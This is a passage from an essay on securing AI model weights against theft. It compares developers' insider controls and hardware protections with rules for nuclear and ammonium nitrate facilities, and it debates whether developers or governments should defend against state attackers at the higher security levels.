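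Rapid progress in AI helps defenders in one respect, because stolen weights lose value as the open-weight models that anyone can download improve. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects, CBS News reports. A developer can therefore concentrate its strongest protection on its newest models, whereas a fuel facility has to guard its whole stock indefinitely because plutonium stolen today will be as dangerous in ten years.

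### Staff who use the asset every day

Only four people at the ammonium nitrate distributor had keys to the cage, and the business could run without anyone else going in. An AI developer could not follow a rule to keep everyone out, because its researchers work with its models all day. The NRC's rules on insiders are therefore more relevant to AI developers than its rules on barriers.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because most of these people need to use the model but few need to read the file that contains it. A developer can let researchers run experiments through software that gives them no access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked two hardware versions of this idea among their ten most important tasks: chips that protect the weights while the model runs, and a tamper-resistant module to store them. If such hardware works, a developer could have 2,000 staff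 using a model and only a handful able to copy it, a number close to the distributor's four key-holders.

Someone must still maintain the hardware and approve exceptions. Developers can require two people for these tasks, but this control can fail if colleagues don't report each other, as when guards at Peach Bottom covered for one another. It may also provide no protection if the second person has never refused a request.

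### Whose job it is to stop a state

Many people who work on AI security think defending against states is the government's job. A company cannot arrest spies, impose sanctions or retaliate. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met even SL3, and that companies might need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave top priority to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Gekker and colleagues also call for public investment in security measures that a company could not justify commercially.

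Belfield explores a much bigger step, in which the United States and its allies would train the largest models in a joint public-private project with extensive security controls. The same project would then hold the models and be responsible for defending them. This would not guarantee their security, since RAND cites severe breaches at US intelligence agencies.

The argument for holding developers responsible even when a state steals a model is that they choose to build these models, profit from them, and decide how many copies exist and who can reach them. No government agency can manage those details from outside. States also use ordinary methods when those work. If a foreign service gets in through an unpatched server or a bribed engineer, the developer has failed to stop an attack that a criminal group could have made, and the state's involvement is a poor excuse. Excusing companies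 whenever a state was responsible would also give careless developers a reason to blame one, and it is often hard to establish who carried out an attack.

The reply is convincing up to about SL3 but less so above it. A regulator could not fairly require a private company to defend itself alone against an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars. SL4 is the difficult case, because a rich developer could pay for much of it but would still need intelligence that only the government has. Nuclear regulation states where the licensee's duty ends and leaves the rest to police and the armed forces. For AI, the attackers above such a line would include some of the most likely thieves, and soldiers could not help once the model had been copied. The government would have to help in advance, through intelligence, vetting and money. Deterrence also depends on developers, because a government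 cannot punish a theft that the developer never detected.
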